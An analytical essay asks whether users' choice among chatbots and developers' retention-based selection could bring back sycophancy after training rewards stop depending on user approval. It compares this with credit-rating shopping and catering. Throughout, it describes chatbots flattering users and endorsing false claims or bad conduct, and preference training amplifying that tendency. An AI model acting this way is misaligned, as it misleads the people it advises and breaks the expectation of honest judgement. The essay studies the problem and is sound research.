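# Can users' choice among chatbots bring sycophancy back after training is reformed?

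## How chatbots are trained and how users choose among them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training turns the program into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and gives advice. Several companies offer such assistants, and a user who dislikes one can quickly switch to another.

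Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Researchers trace much of it to a training method that rewards answers people like, and one group of remedies would stop basing the reward on what users like. Users could still switch to another chatbot, though, and developers would still track who comes back. Competition for users might therefore bring sycophancy back even after training stops rewarding it.

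### Agreeing with a claim and approving of a deed

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he told his flatmate to stop moaning about a cold and take the antibiotics left in the cupboard, because antibiotics kill cold viruses. He asks whether he handled it well. The chatbot answers that he is right about antibiotics and that his frankness showed that he cared.

That reply endorses the false claim that antibiotics work on viruses, which anyone can check in a reference book. It also approves of what he did, which is a matter of judgment that can't be looked up, though most people would probably have told him he was unkind and a little reckless.

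In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "social sycophancy" to mean approval of a user's actions, outlook and self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this way even when it openly disagrees with the user. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that he did what was right for him, it contradicts his words but tells him what he hoped to hear. Because such cases have no answer key, the researchers compared the models' responses with human judgments. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, using only posts where readers had blamed the writer. These votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, but they come from neither the model nor the person asking. On average, eleven models took the writer's side in 51% of these cases.

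OpenAI's published rules for its models make a similar distinction. Under these rules, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the facts in an answer should not change with how a user phrases the question, and a user who wants a critique of his work should get "a firm sounding board" instead of automatic praise.

Warmth alone does not count as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as supporting the user in a way that compromises the answer's independent judgement, so politeness, empathy and honest agreement do not qualify. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5, but merely correct if it agrees that the answer is 6. According to *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers broadly agree that a model should not change its judgement to match the user's, while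 the case against praise and validation depends on the context. The distinction between warmth and sycophancy matters for any argument about markets, because a user who leaves a curt assistant for a kind one has not necessarily chosen a sycophantic one.

Findings on sycophancy are also hard to combine because studies measure it differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists measures ranging from agreement with false statements to support for a user's politics. Results for one kind of sycophancy are weak evidence about another.

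The word "sycophancy" can mislead, because a human sycophant wants something from the person he flatters. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces sycophancy in AI to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices, all of which a company chooses.

### How training on preferences rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model, describes the usual training process. Engineers take a base model and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

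Preference-based training scores a chatbot's answers using people's judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to predict what raters would choose, and its predictions serve as the scores. A slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user is enough to produce flattery, even if nobody wants it.

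*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify raters' small bias toward answers that agree with the user. Under a standard reward model, raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If 60% of raters' choices favor an answer that agrees with a user's false statement over one that corrects it, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

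Training reweights each answer by e^(β × score), where β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. This formula comes from the paper, which assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In an invented example where all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A base model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 27% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5.

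If raters tend to prefer the correction, the same arithmetic drives sycophancy down. To test which way the preference runs, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a wrong belief on the user's part ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. They then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a large share given that they were wrong, while the correcting answers scored higher on the majority. The scores also predicted behaviour. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and fell on the others.

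An older estimate suggests a modest bias in the human judgements themselves. *PARROT* (2025) reports that Sharma and colleagues found, in about 15,000 comparisons, that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of selection by about 6%. Raters may find a supportive answer more pleasant even when they don't share the belief, or they may share the user's misconception and reward their own opinion. If sharing the misconception contributes much to the bias, the bias should be worst where the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

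A user-independent reward is a training signal that does not come from the person receiving the advice. Its main forms are checked answers (a proof checker or a software test passes or fails the output), ratings by third parties who did not ask the question, and ratings by another AI model, often one applying written rules. In the earlier example of the man with the antibiotics, if his thumbs-up feeds the reward, the reply is rewarded because he liked it. Under a user-independent reward, the same reply would be scored only by the checker or the outside rater, whether or not he liked it.

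In practice, training combines several signals. OpenAI says the ones it weighs include correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its own rules, and whether users like the answers. A full reform would drop the last of these and keep the rest.

### The choice that comes after training

Training produces candidate models, and the developer must decide which to release. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes this process for a programming assistant. The developers first use benchmarks to eliminate some candidates. They then use the remaining models in their own work, human evaluators compare them, and the few that are left go to an A/B test with real users. Candidates have to satisfy both target metrics, which the team wants to raise, and guardrail metrics, which are used to detect damage elsewhere.

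An A/B test gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. Which version does better depends on what the developer measures. OpenAI has described small tests before a release that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All three record users' reactions, and the company collects them whether or not they also contribute to the reward used in training.

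An obvious measure for consumer products is retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. If 100 people use a chatbot on Monday and 40 of them open it again on Tuesday, its next-day retention is 40%. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent but does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI treats a return as a sign of usefulness and expects people whom ChatGPT helps to keep paying for a subscription. This is reasonable, since people do come back to useful tools, but they also come back to pleasant company, and retention does not distinguish between the two.

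*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how such measurements were used to develop a series of chat models built to be engaging. The team made seven versions between January and July 2024 and chose among them mostly with offline scores. It then ran small A/B tests on three of them to see whether better scores corresponded to wider and deeper engagement. The estimated effects were positive, although some were too noisy to rule out zero effect, and they gave the team the confidence to launch.

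Selection by returning users can work even without further training of the model. The method in *SAGE* (2026) rewrites a chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In each cycle, the team generated new prompts from recent conversations, tested them against the current one for about 48 hours, and adopted the best performer. The measured gains over eight cycles add up to a 29.4% relative rise in next-day retention. That figure is too high, because repeatedly choosing the prompt with the largest measured gain favors prompts whose results were inflated by chance, a bias called the winner's curse. The app's separate usage records show a 13.7% relative rise over the same period, some of which may be due to other changes in the app. After correction for the winner's curse, the cumulative gain was still statistically distinguishable from zero from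 the fifth cycle onward.

Users' approval can affect chatbots through training and through users' choice of which chatbot to use. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of the social sycophancy study, describes three ways the problem could compound: users come to rely more on models that flatter them, developers have little reason to curb a trait that drives engagement, and users' positive feedback goes into training. A user-independent reward removes only the third. This leaves open whether users' approval can still decide which models survive.

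Users' choice among chatbots can in principle bring sycophancy back after training is reformed, but only if the chatbots differ in how much they flatter and the more flattering ones keep more of their users. Shapira and colleagues prove the corresponding result for single answers. When several answers are drawn and only the one with the highest reward is kept, any trait that is over-represented among the top-scoring answers becomes more common in the output. The same logic applies when models are selected by how well they retain users, although the proof and experiments cover only answers.

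The size of the effect is much less clear. Choosing one candidate out of eight conveys at most three bits of information about what users like, far less than the many thousands of scored answers in a training run. But a company can repeat the choice with every update, and small gains add up. Selection also happens more slowly between companies, since those that keep more users have more revenue to build their next model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes this in terms of an ordinary market, in which AI companies supply sycophancy and users demand it, or demand AI advice generally.

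### Shopping and catering

Flattery could become more common in such a market through shopping or catering. Shopping means that a customer picks the most favourable adviser among several whose standards stay the same. Catering means that an adviser relaxes its standards to win or keep customers. The terms come from research on credit ratings, where the company selling a security picks the agency that rates it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes a seller who collects several opinions and keeps the most favourable from an agency that stretches its own standards to win the business.

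Suppose two chatbots have equal numbers of users, who all bring quarrels in which they were at fault. The franker chatbot takes the user's side 20% of the time and the more agreeable one 60%, for an average of 40% across all conversations. If users switch until the agreeable chatbot has three quarters of them, the average rises to 50% through shopping alone, without a change in either chatbot. Catering occurs if the franker chatbot's developer sees users leaving and releases a more agreeable version, which also affects the people who had stayed because they wanted frankness.

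A company can cater to users even if nobody there wants a chatbot that flatters. If a team releases whichever candidate retains the most users, and that candidate flatters more, the team has relaxed its standards even if nobody checked for flattery. Griffin and colleagues point out that companies face competitive pressure to cater because customers can shop. Shopping shows up when users move between products that stay the same, while catering shows up in successive versions of a single product and in the developer's reasons for releasing them.

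## How companies choosing their credit rater weakened independence rules

Companies that sell bonds have chosen and paid their own raters since the 1970s, so credit rating offers a long record of how advice changes when clients shop for favourable opinions and advisers cater to them. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators tried to separate raters' judgement from their income, but companies could still choose their raters.

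### What a rating is for and who pays

A company that issues a bond borrows money from investors and promises to repay it with interest. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to break that promise and how much investors would then get back. Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a bond in default, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as "investment grade", and those below count as speculative, or junk. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business.

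Ratings save investors from having to study tens of thousands of securities. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that ratings also matter in law. Many pension funds and money market funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. A single notch can therefore determine who may buy a bond. Because these rules depend only on the published rating, inflated ratings do harm even when sophisticated investors recognize that they are inflated.

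Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals, but cheap photocopying undermined that business in the early 1970s. Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, add that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 made issuers more eager to have someone vouch for their debt. Under the issuer-pays arrangement that followed, the company selling the bond chooses and pays the agency, and investors read the rating for free. In early 2008 S&P charged corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in up to $212,500. Issuers want high ratings because these lower the interest they must offer, whereas investors want accurate ones to help them decide what to buy.

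S&P began charging corporate issuers for ratings in 1974, when Moody's already did so. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Bae, Driss and Roberts review, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and rose to a similar level afterwards. The rise was larger for issuers of weaker bonds, who had the most to gain from a generous rating, and for big, frequent issuers, who had the most business to offer in return.

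Issuers have the most room to choose a rating agency in structured products. An investment bank pools many loans and sells claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, and the top tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out. The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors pay the most for it, and the agencies decide how large the tranches below it must be.

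Before committing to an agency, the bank can ask each one how large a cushion it would require beneath the AAA tranche. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation*, a study of commercial mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pass on payments from loans on offices, shops and similar property), treats this as an auction. Each agency "bids" a cushion, and the bank then pays a chosen few to publish their ratings. Before the 2010 reforms, according to Griffin and colleagues, a bank that disliked an agency's answer could also pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

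In 2010, according to Bae, Driss and Roberts, the investment firm Redwood Trust approached two rating agencies about a new mortgage bond. S&P had reservations about parts of the deal. Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with a AAA rating. Moody's need not have bent its standards, since two honest agencies can disagree.

### The best of several honest opinions

When issuers can shop among rating agencies, ratings are inflated even if every agency is honest. The economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed this in 2009 with a model in which each agency gives an unbiased forecast of a security's value.

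Suppose a bond deserves an A. Each agency's rating is correct on average, but with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch and are independent of other agencies' errors. An issuer who must publish whatever rating a single agency gives gets an A on average.

If the issuer sees two opinions and publishes the higher, the published rating equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the published rating is too high by half the average gap. For two independent bell curves with a standard deviation of one notch, the gap averages 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, which makes the published rating 0.56 notches too high on average. The best of three opinions is 0.85 notches too high on average. Each agency in the example is unbiased, so the inflation comes entirely from the issuer withholding the lower opinions.

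The bias grows in proportion to the agencies' errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of a notch, the highest of three ratings is on average only 0.21 notches too high, but if the standard deviation is two notches, it is 1.69 notches too high. An ordinary company's bond is relatively easy to rate, because the agencies read the same public accounts and apply familiar ratios. A pool of thousands of mortgages is much harder, because its safety depends on how many of the loans would fail together in a downturn, which a balance sheet doesn't show.

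Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers had little incentive to shop for ratings until securities became complex enough for agencies to disagree about them. This would explain why ratings don't appear to have been steadily inflated during the decades that issuers had been paying for them, since upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis.

Moody's and S&P did disagree. Griffin and colleagues compared their assumptions about the same 716 collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, which repackage loans and other debts into tranches. The agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average, and their assumptions about how far defaults would coincide differed by 57.2%. In the same model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%.

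A company that shops for ratings gains only from errors that the agencies don't share. If the two agencies in the example use much of the same data, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the higher of their two ratings is on average 0.40 notches too high instead of 0.56. If both make exactly the same mistake, shopping doesn't raise the rating, however large the mistake is.

Investors could in principle correct for the bias, but only if they know how many agencies the issuer consulted. If it consulted three, they can lower the published rating by 0.85 notches. Griffin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which full disclosure of this kind makes ratings shopping harmless. But capital rules don't change automatically when a AAA rating comes to mean something weaker.

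### When the agency relaxes its own standards

The arithmetic so far leaves out any reaction by agencies to losing business, which Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) model in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, an agency can understate risk to attract business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some trusting investors take ratings at face value. The agency weighs the fee it can earn now by inflating a rating against the future business it would lose if investors caught it.

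Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency earns $200,000 if it gives a weak bond a top rating and nothing if it refuses. If it gives the rating, there is a 10% chance that the bond fails and ruins the agency's reputation, which would cost it $3 million in future profits. The expected loss of $300,000 is more than the fee, so the agency does better by refusing. If a rival enters the market and halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $150,000 and inflating the rating becomes profitable. A boom that instead cuts the chance of failure to 5% has the same effect.

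Competition among rating agencies can hurt investors by giving issuers more opinions to pick from and by leaving each agency with less future income to protect. Bolton and colleagues conclude that when issuers can shop for ratings, two agencies serve investors worse than a monopoly with the same rating policy. They propose that issuers pay before they see a rating and that every rating an agency produces be published.

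Competition might instead make an agency more careful about its reputation, because its customers could leave for a rival. To find out which effect is stronger, economists have looked most closely at what happened when Fitch grew into a serious competitor.

### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch was a minor agency until it merged with a European rival in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, though its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used this variation to test whether ratings by Moody's and S&P rose more in the industries where Fitch's share grew more between 1995 and 2006.

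Firms' credit ratings rose modestly as Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with ratings 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a notch. Comparing each firm with itself over time and controlling for its accounts reduced the estimate to about one firm in nine and weakened the statistical evidence. For individual bonds, the estimate was about one in seventeen.

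The ratings also became less informative. In one specification, firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which is evidence against the explanation that default was harder to predict there.

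Shopping can't easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so an issuer couldn't suppress a bad rating from either. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two, which suggests that disappointed issuers went to Fitch for another opinion, and that would lower the estimate. So if the effect is real, it is mostly catering. Becker and Milbourn think the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations once Fitch threatened their future profits.

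Researchers still dispute whether the effect is real. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argue that something about certain industries may have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. After controlling for such unobserved industry effects, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for constant differences between industries, so the disagreement is presumably about differences that changed over the period.

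The 2015 result weakens the case considerably, but finding no effect on the level of ratings would not by itself explain why ratings predicted default less well. Bae, who worked on both the 2015 paper and the 2017 review, treats the question as open for corporate bonds. The review finds the evidence much stronger for structured products, where a few investment banks bring most of the business and outsiders have more difficulty checking the ratings.

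### Shopping or catering in CDOs

In 2007, about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with 1% of corporate issues. By the middle of 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDO tranches from 2005–2007 that it had originally rated AAA, and 80% had fallen below investment grade. Bae, Driss and Roberts cite these figures from earlier research.

Such a collapse doesn't by itself show that agencies were competing for business. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) argues that one of the main causes was that agencies relied on statistical models that didn't account for many loans defaulting together in a bad economy. If every agency made that mistake, issuers couldn't benefit from it by choosing one agency over another.

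To separate shopping from catering, Griffin and colleagues compared tranches that had AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P with tranches that had a AAA rating from only one. If issuers shop but agencies keep to their standards, tranches that two agencies independently rated AAA should be safer, because those with only one AAA rating may have failed to meet the other agency's standards. Investors apparently expected this, since they accepted lower yields on tranches with two ratings.

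Those tranches defaulted more often. Pure shopping also does not fit well with how common double ratings were. Between 1997 and 2007, 84.7% of the AAA CDO capital with a rating from one of the two agencies also had a rating from the other. Where both agencies had rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the two ratings were identical for 96.3% of the capital, even though the agencies' assumptions differed widely.

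The agreement came partly from adjustments the agencies made to their models' results. When Moody's approach allowed a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P adjusted its own figure upwards by 7% on average. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying debts were more generous by the same margin, Moody's adjusted its figure upwards by 3.5%. Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, which they should not have done if the agencies had good reasons to depart from their models, such as information the models left out. The agency that was originally more pessimistic about a CDO's assets also went on to downgrade it more, so the doubts it had set aside when issuing the rating were right.

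*Credit Rating Crisis* found some evidence of ratings shopping in a different sample, where tranches with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded. But more than 80% of the tranches in that sample had two or three raters, and Griffin and colleagues point out that the data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. I put more weight on the later comparison for CDOs because it shows the agencies' assumptions directly, though some shopping may have occurred in other products.

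The agencies knew they could lose business by refusing a deal. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team at Moody's that rated many of these CDOs, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse just one especially doubtful deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. An analyst who expects that outcome may not refuse the next doubtful deal.

### What the reforms separated

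In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached a settlement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch over securities backed by home loans. Until then, an agency that reviewed a proposed deal usually earned its fee only if the bank hired it to publish a rating. The three agencies agreed to charge for the review either way and to disclose which deals they had reviewed, so that investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency and dropped it.

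The settlement came close to the remedy of Bolton and colleagues. The fee for a first opinion no longer depended on its content, but the bank still decided whose rating to publish and whom to approach next time. There was also little chance to test the settlement, because it lasted three and a half years and by 2008 banks had almost stopped issuing new home-loan securities without government backing.

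The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed conflicts of interest inside the rating agencies through its Rule 17g-5. Amendments in 2009 barred people who decide ratings from negotiating fees. They also required a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product to let other registered agencies see the same data. An agency the bank hadn't hired could then publish its own rating and show that the hired agency's was too generous. But nobody paid for these extra ratings, and few appeared.

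The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law to come out of the financial crisis, further separated ratings from sales. SEC rules implementing the Act bar anyone who sells or markets an agency's services from taking part in rating decisions. The Act also required federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their own rules, which should make an inflated rating less valuable. Issuers continued to choose and pay their raters because the SEC never adopted a system for assigning raters to deals.

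### Ratings after the reforms

New agencies entered structured finance after the financial crisis. In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent found that these entrants gave higher ratings than the incumbents. Agencies might have been expected to be careful in this period, because the incumbents' reputations were extremely poor and inflating ratings could win little fee income. The incumbents' own ratings also appeared to become more generous in product types where entrants gained market share, though Flynn and Ghent call this evidence only suggestive. They also found that incumbents' ratings rose with issuers shopping for ratings.

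S&P lost most of its business in one large part of the commercial mortgage-backed securities market after a procedural mistake. *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, compares S&P's standards with those of its rivals, which is possible because several agencies rate most of these securities. S&P became more lenient than the others after losing the business, and the number of deals it was hired for partly recovered. The timing fits well with S&P easing its standards to attract customers, but it doesn't prove that the easier standards brought them back.

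Regulators eventually punished S&P by banning it for a year from rating commercial mortgage deals that pool loans to many borrowers. When S&P returned in 2016, investors worried about an "arms race" among agencies, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS*.

The evidence from government bonds is more encouraging. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of national governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller Canadian agency, gained share. The paper also reports that stronger regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Regulation can therefore restrain catering to some degree even when customers still choose their rater.

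The argument has since moved to private ratings, which only the parties to a deal and their regulators see. American life insurers hold many private loans with such ratings. A higher rating lowers the capital an insurer must set aside, so insurers have a reason to prefer generous ratings, although investors would normally want accurate ones. In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that smaller agencies competing for this work might inflate their ratings. The agencies defend their standards, and many of the loans are too recent for default records to show whether the ratings are inflated. Since the start of 2026, the American state insurance regulators' valuation office has been able to challenge a private rating that differs from its own assessment by three notches or more, but insurers and borrowers can still choose the rater.

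### Did choice undo the rules or escape them?

Becker and Milbourn's data end in 2006, and those of Griffin and colleagues largely precede the reforms. Their results show why people wanted new rules, but not how well those rules worked. They therefore don't support the claim that regulators made raters independent and that shopping then weakened their independence.

The later evidence points to a gap in the rules more than to their erosion. Even if an agency keeps its analysts out of fee discussions, its managers can still see that it is losing deals and adopt easier criteria, which the analysts then apply in good faith. S&P's behaviour after it lost commercial mortgage business fits this pattern, and a ban on analysts negotiating fees would not have prevented it. The New York settlement and the data-sharing rule tried to make ratings shopping less rewarding or more visible, but they still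 let issuers choose their raters.

It also matters who chooses the rater. Xia, whose work Bae, Driss and Roberts review, found that S&P's ratings became lower and responded more closely to market measures of risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Competition from an investor-paid agency thus seems to have improved ratings, whereas agencies competing for issuers' money have often become more generous.

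Training a chatbot with a reward that doesn't depend on its users is like banning rating analysts from negotiating fees, because in both cases the company can still cater to its customers. The comparison is imperfect, since a bond issuer profits when other people believe an inflated rating, while a chatbot's flattery may mislead the user being flattered.

Vehicle-emissions testing shows the same gap outside finance. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million inspections at more than 11,000 testing facilities in New York State. The state set the test, but drivers chose where to take it. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. This is what one would expect if inspectors passed dirty cars to keep customers, though the data can't show their motives. Drivers know they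 want a pass, but people who ask chatbots for advice may sincerely want the truth and still return to a chatbot that flatters them.

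## The view that users will bring flattery back

Some people would expect flattery to persist after companies reform how they train chatbots, because the reform doesn't change why users come back. A user who hears that he was right leaves satisfied, and he may take his satisfaction as a sign that the advice was good and return.

### How far its supporters go

Cheng and colleagues come close to this view in their study of social sycophancy. They think it "unlikely that market forces alone will mitigate" the harm, because training objectives and users' incentives both reinforce sycophancy. They therefore suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before its release. Their argument concerns today's models, which companies train on people's approval. Their experiments don't test whether users' incentives alone would be enough to bring sycophancy back after that training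 is reformed.

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that *Science* published with the study. Friction here means the discomfort of dealing with people who disagree. Cheng says in an article from Stanford University (2026) that this friction can be productive. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says that subtle flattery "makes us feel good" and that people aren't really aware of the dangers. Her remarks there explain why users might drift towards a flattering chatbot without resisting, but they include no prediction of how companies would respond.

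David Rozado takes the strongest form of this view in *The Age of AI Flattery*. He writes that chatbots' tendency to affirm is "mostly shaped by commercial competition and user choices", and he expects fiercer competition to push developers to put engagement and market share ahead of accuracy. He also ran an informal test of 2,400 conversations in which a simulated user challenged a chatbot's first answer on an everyday topic such as travel or relationships. Another model then judged whether the chatbot's reply to the challenge contained flattery. The share of replies judged flattering was about 10% for some models and more than 50% for others.

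That spread would give users something to choose between. But Rozado was counting things like praise for an "insightful" objection, which is much milder than endorsing a bad plan. When his simulated users insisted on conspiracy theories, between 3% and 20% of replies offered some validation, depending on the model. The newer models he tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which companies have since replaced, and no real users chose between them.

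In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls sycophancy a design decision that companies make for profit. If he is right, a company could decide otherwise, but the profit motive would remain after training is reformed. Georgetown Law doubts that companies will adopt strong measures against sycophancy on their own, because such measures may conflict with how they make money.

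### Asking several chatbots

The simplest way for a user to get agreement is to ask several chatbots. Suppose a man plans to resign by sending an angry email to the whole company, and each of four chatbots has a 20% chance of endorsing this mistaken plan. The chance that none endorses it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so if he asks all four, he has a 59% chance of getting at least one endorsement.

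The example assumes that he asks each chatbot the same question and follows whichever one agrees. It also assumes that the chatbots err independently, so an objection from one doesn't help predict the next one's answer.

On these assumptions, a determined user can undo much of a reform. If better training cut each chatbot's rate from 20% to 5%, someone who asked all four would still get at least one endorsement 19% of the time, about the same as from asking one chatbot before the reform. This can happen without a fault in any of the four models, just as an issuer can get an inflated rating by shopping among honest agencies.

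Real chatbots probably don't err independently, which reduces the gain from asking several. Their developers train them on much of the same text, and the user tells each the same one-sided story. Suppose the four chatbots all give the same answer half the time and answer independently the other half. The chance of finding an endorsement is then half of 20% plus half of 59%, or 40%. If they always give the same answer, the chance stays at 20% however many he asks.

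Average rates are a poor guide to how much real chatbots overlap in personal advice. The eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested took the writer's side in an average of 51% of the Reddit quarrels. If they all supported the same writers, someone whom one model opposed would gain nothing by asking another. If each model's answer were independent of the others, at least one of four models with that rate would support the writer 94% of the time.

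A user can also shop for answers within one chatbot by asking again, because its wording is partly random and a second answer may differ. Shopping takes effort either way, and it probably matters most for people who have already made up their minds and want agreement.

### Moving to another provider

Leaving a frank chatbot for good takes less effort than asking four chatbots every time. Suppose a flattering chatbot and a frank one start with equal numbers of users, and each month the flattering one keeps 90% of its users while the frank one keeps 85%. After a year, the flattering chatbot has 28% of its original users left (0.9¹²) and the frank one has 14% (0.85¹²), so a difference of five percentage points in monthly retention has left the flattering chatbot with about twice as many of its original users.

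This example assumes that flattery causes the whole gap and that the monthly rates stay constant, although users who remain after several months are usually the more loyal ones. It also ignores new users and assumes that everyone who leaves stops using both chatbots. That last assumption makes a large difference. If everyone who leaves one chatbot joins the other, the flattering one ends up with 60% of all users, because 10% of 60 and 15% of 40 are both 6, so equal numbers switch each way. The split also settles at 60 to 40 if people who leave never come back but equal numbers of newcomers try each chatbot every month.

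A 60–40 split in favor of the more agreeable chatbot doesn't change much by itself. If the two chatbots side with the user 60% and 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, moving from equal shares to 60–40 raises the average across all conversations from 40% to 44%. The commercial effect is larger, since the frank chatbot's developer now faces a rival with 50% more users and so has a reason to make its own chatbot more agreeable.

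The five-point gap is invented. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to a flattering model, but a stated intention doesn't give us a monthly retention rate. People also use the same chatbot for code, homework and recipes as well as for advice about quarrels, and a user who likes its code may keep using it even if its answers about his behaviour don't flatter him.

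### Getting agreement without leaving

Users can also change how their current chatbot answers. Depending on the product, they may be able to go back to an older model, choose a personality or write standing instructions. These methods would work even if one company supplied every chatbot.

Reforming training doesn't change older models, so people who stay with one will still get any flattery it learned in training until the company withdraws the model.

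Instructions are harder to block, and the experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which people discussed their own quarrels shows how powerful they can be. The researchers used GPT-4o for both groups, instructing it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as the opposite for the other. With the flattering instruction, the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do without one. The researchers gave these instructions at the system level, which developers normally use to set a product's behaviour, and a user's own request may carry less weight.

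A user-independent reward doesn't obviously help here. If an outside checker scores how well a model follows instructions, and a user tells the model to take his side, a flattering answer may score well. Reformers would have to decide which instructions the model should refuse, and refusing a request for encouragement is harder to justify than refusing to call a false statement true.

Personality settings can avoid this problem. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies separately from whether they endorsed what the user had done. Endorsement made participants feel more in the right, while a warm, informal tone had no significant effect on that judgement. A company could therefore make a chatbot warmer without making it endorse users more, if it tested for the difference. Without such testing, a user who picks "supportive" because he wants kindness may also get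 approval he didn't ask for.

### Choosing the model that everyone gets

The remaining route requires only that users come back. A developer that trains its candidate models on a reward independent of users may still release the one that retains the most users. All its users then get that model, including those who never compare chatbots.

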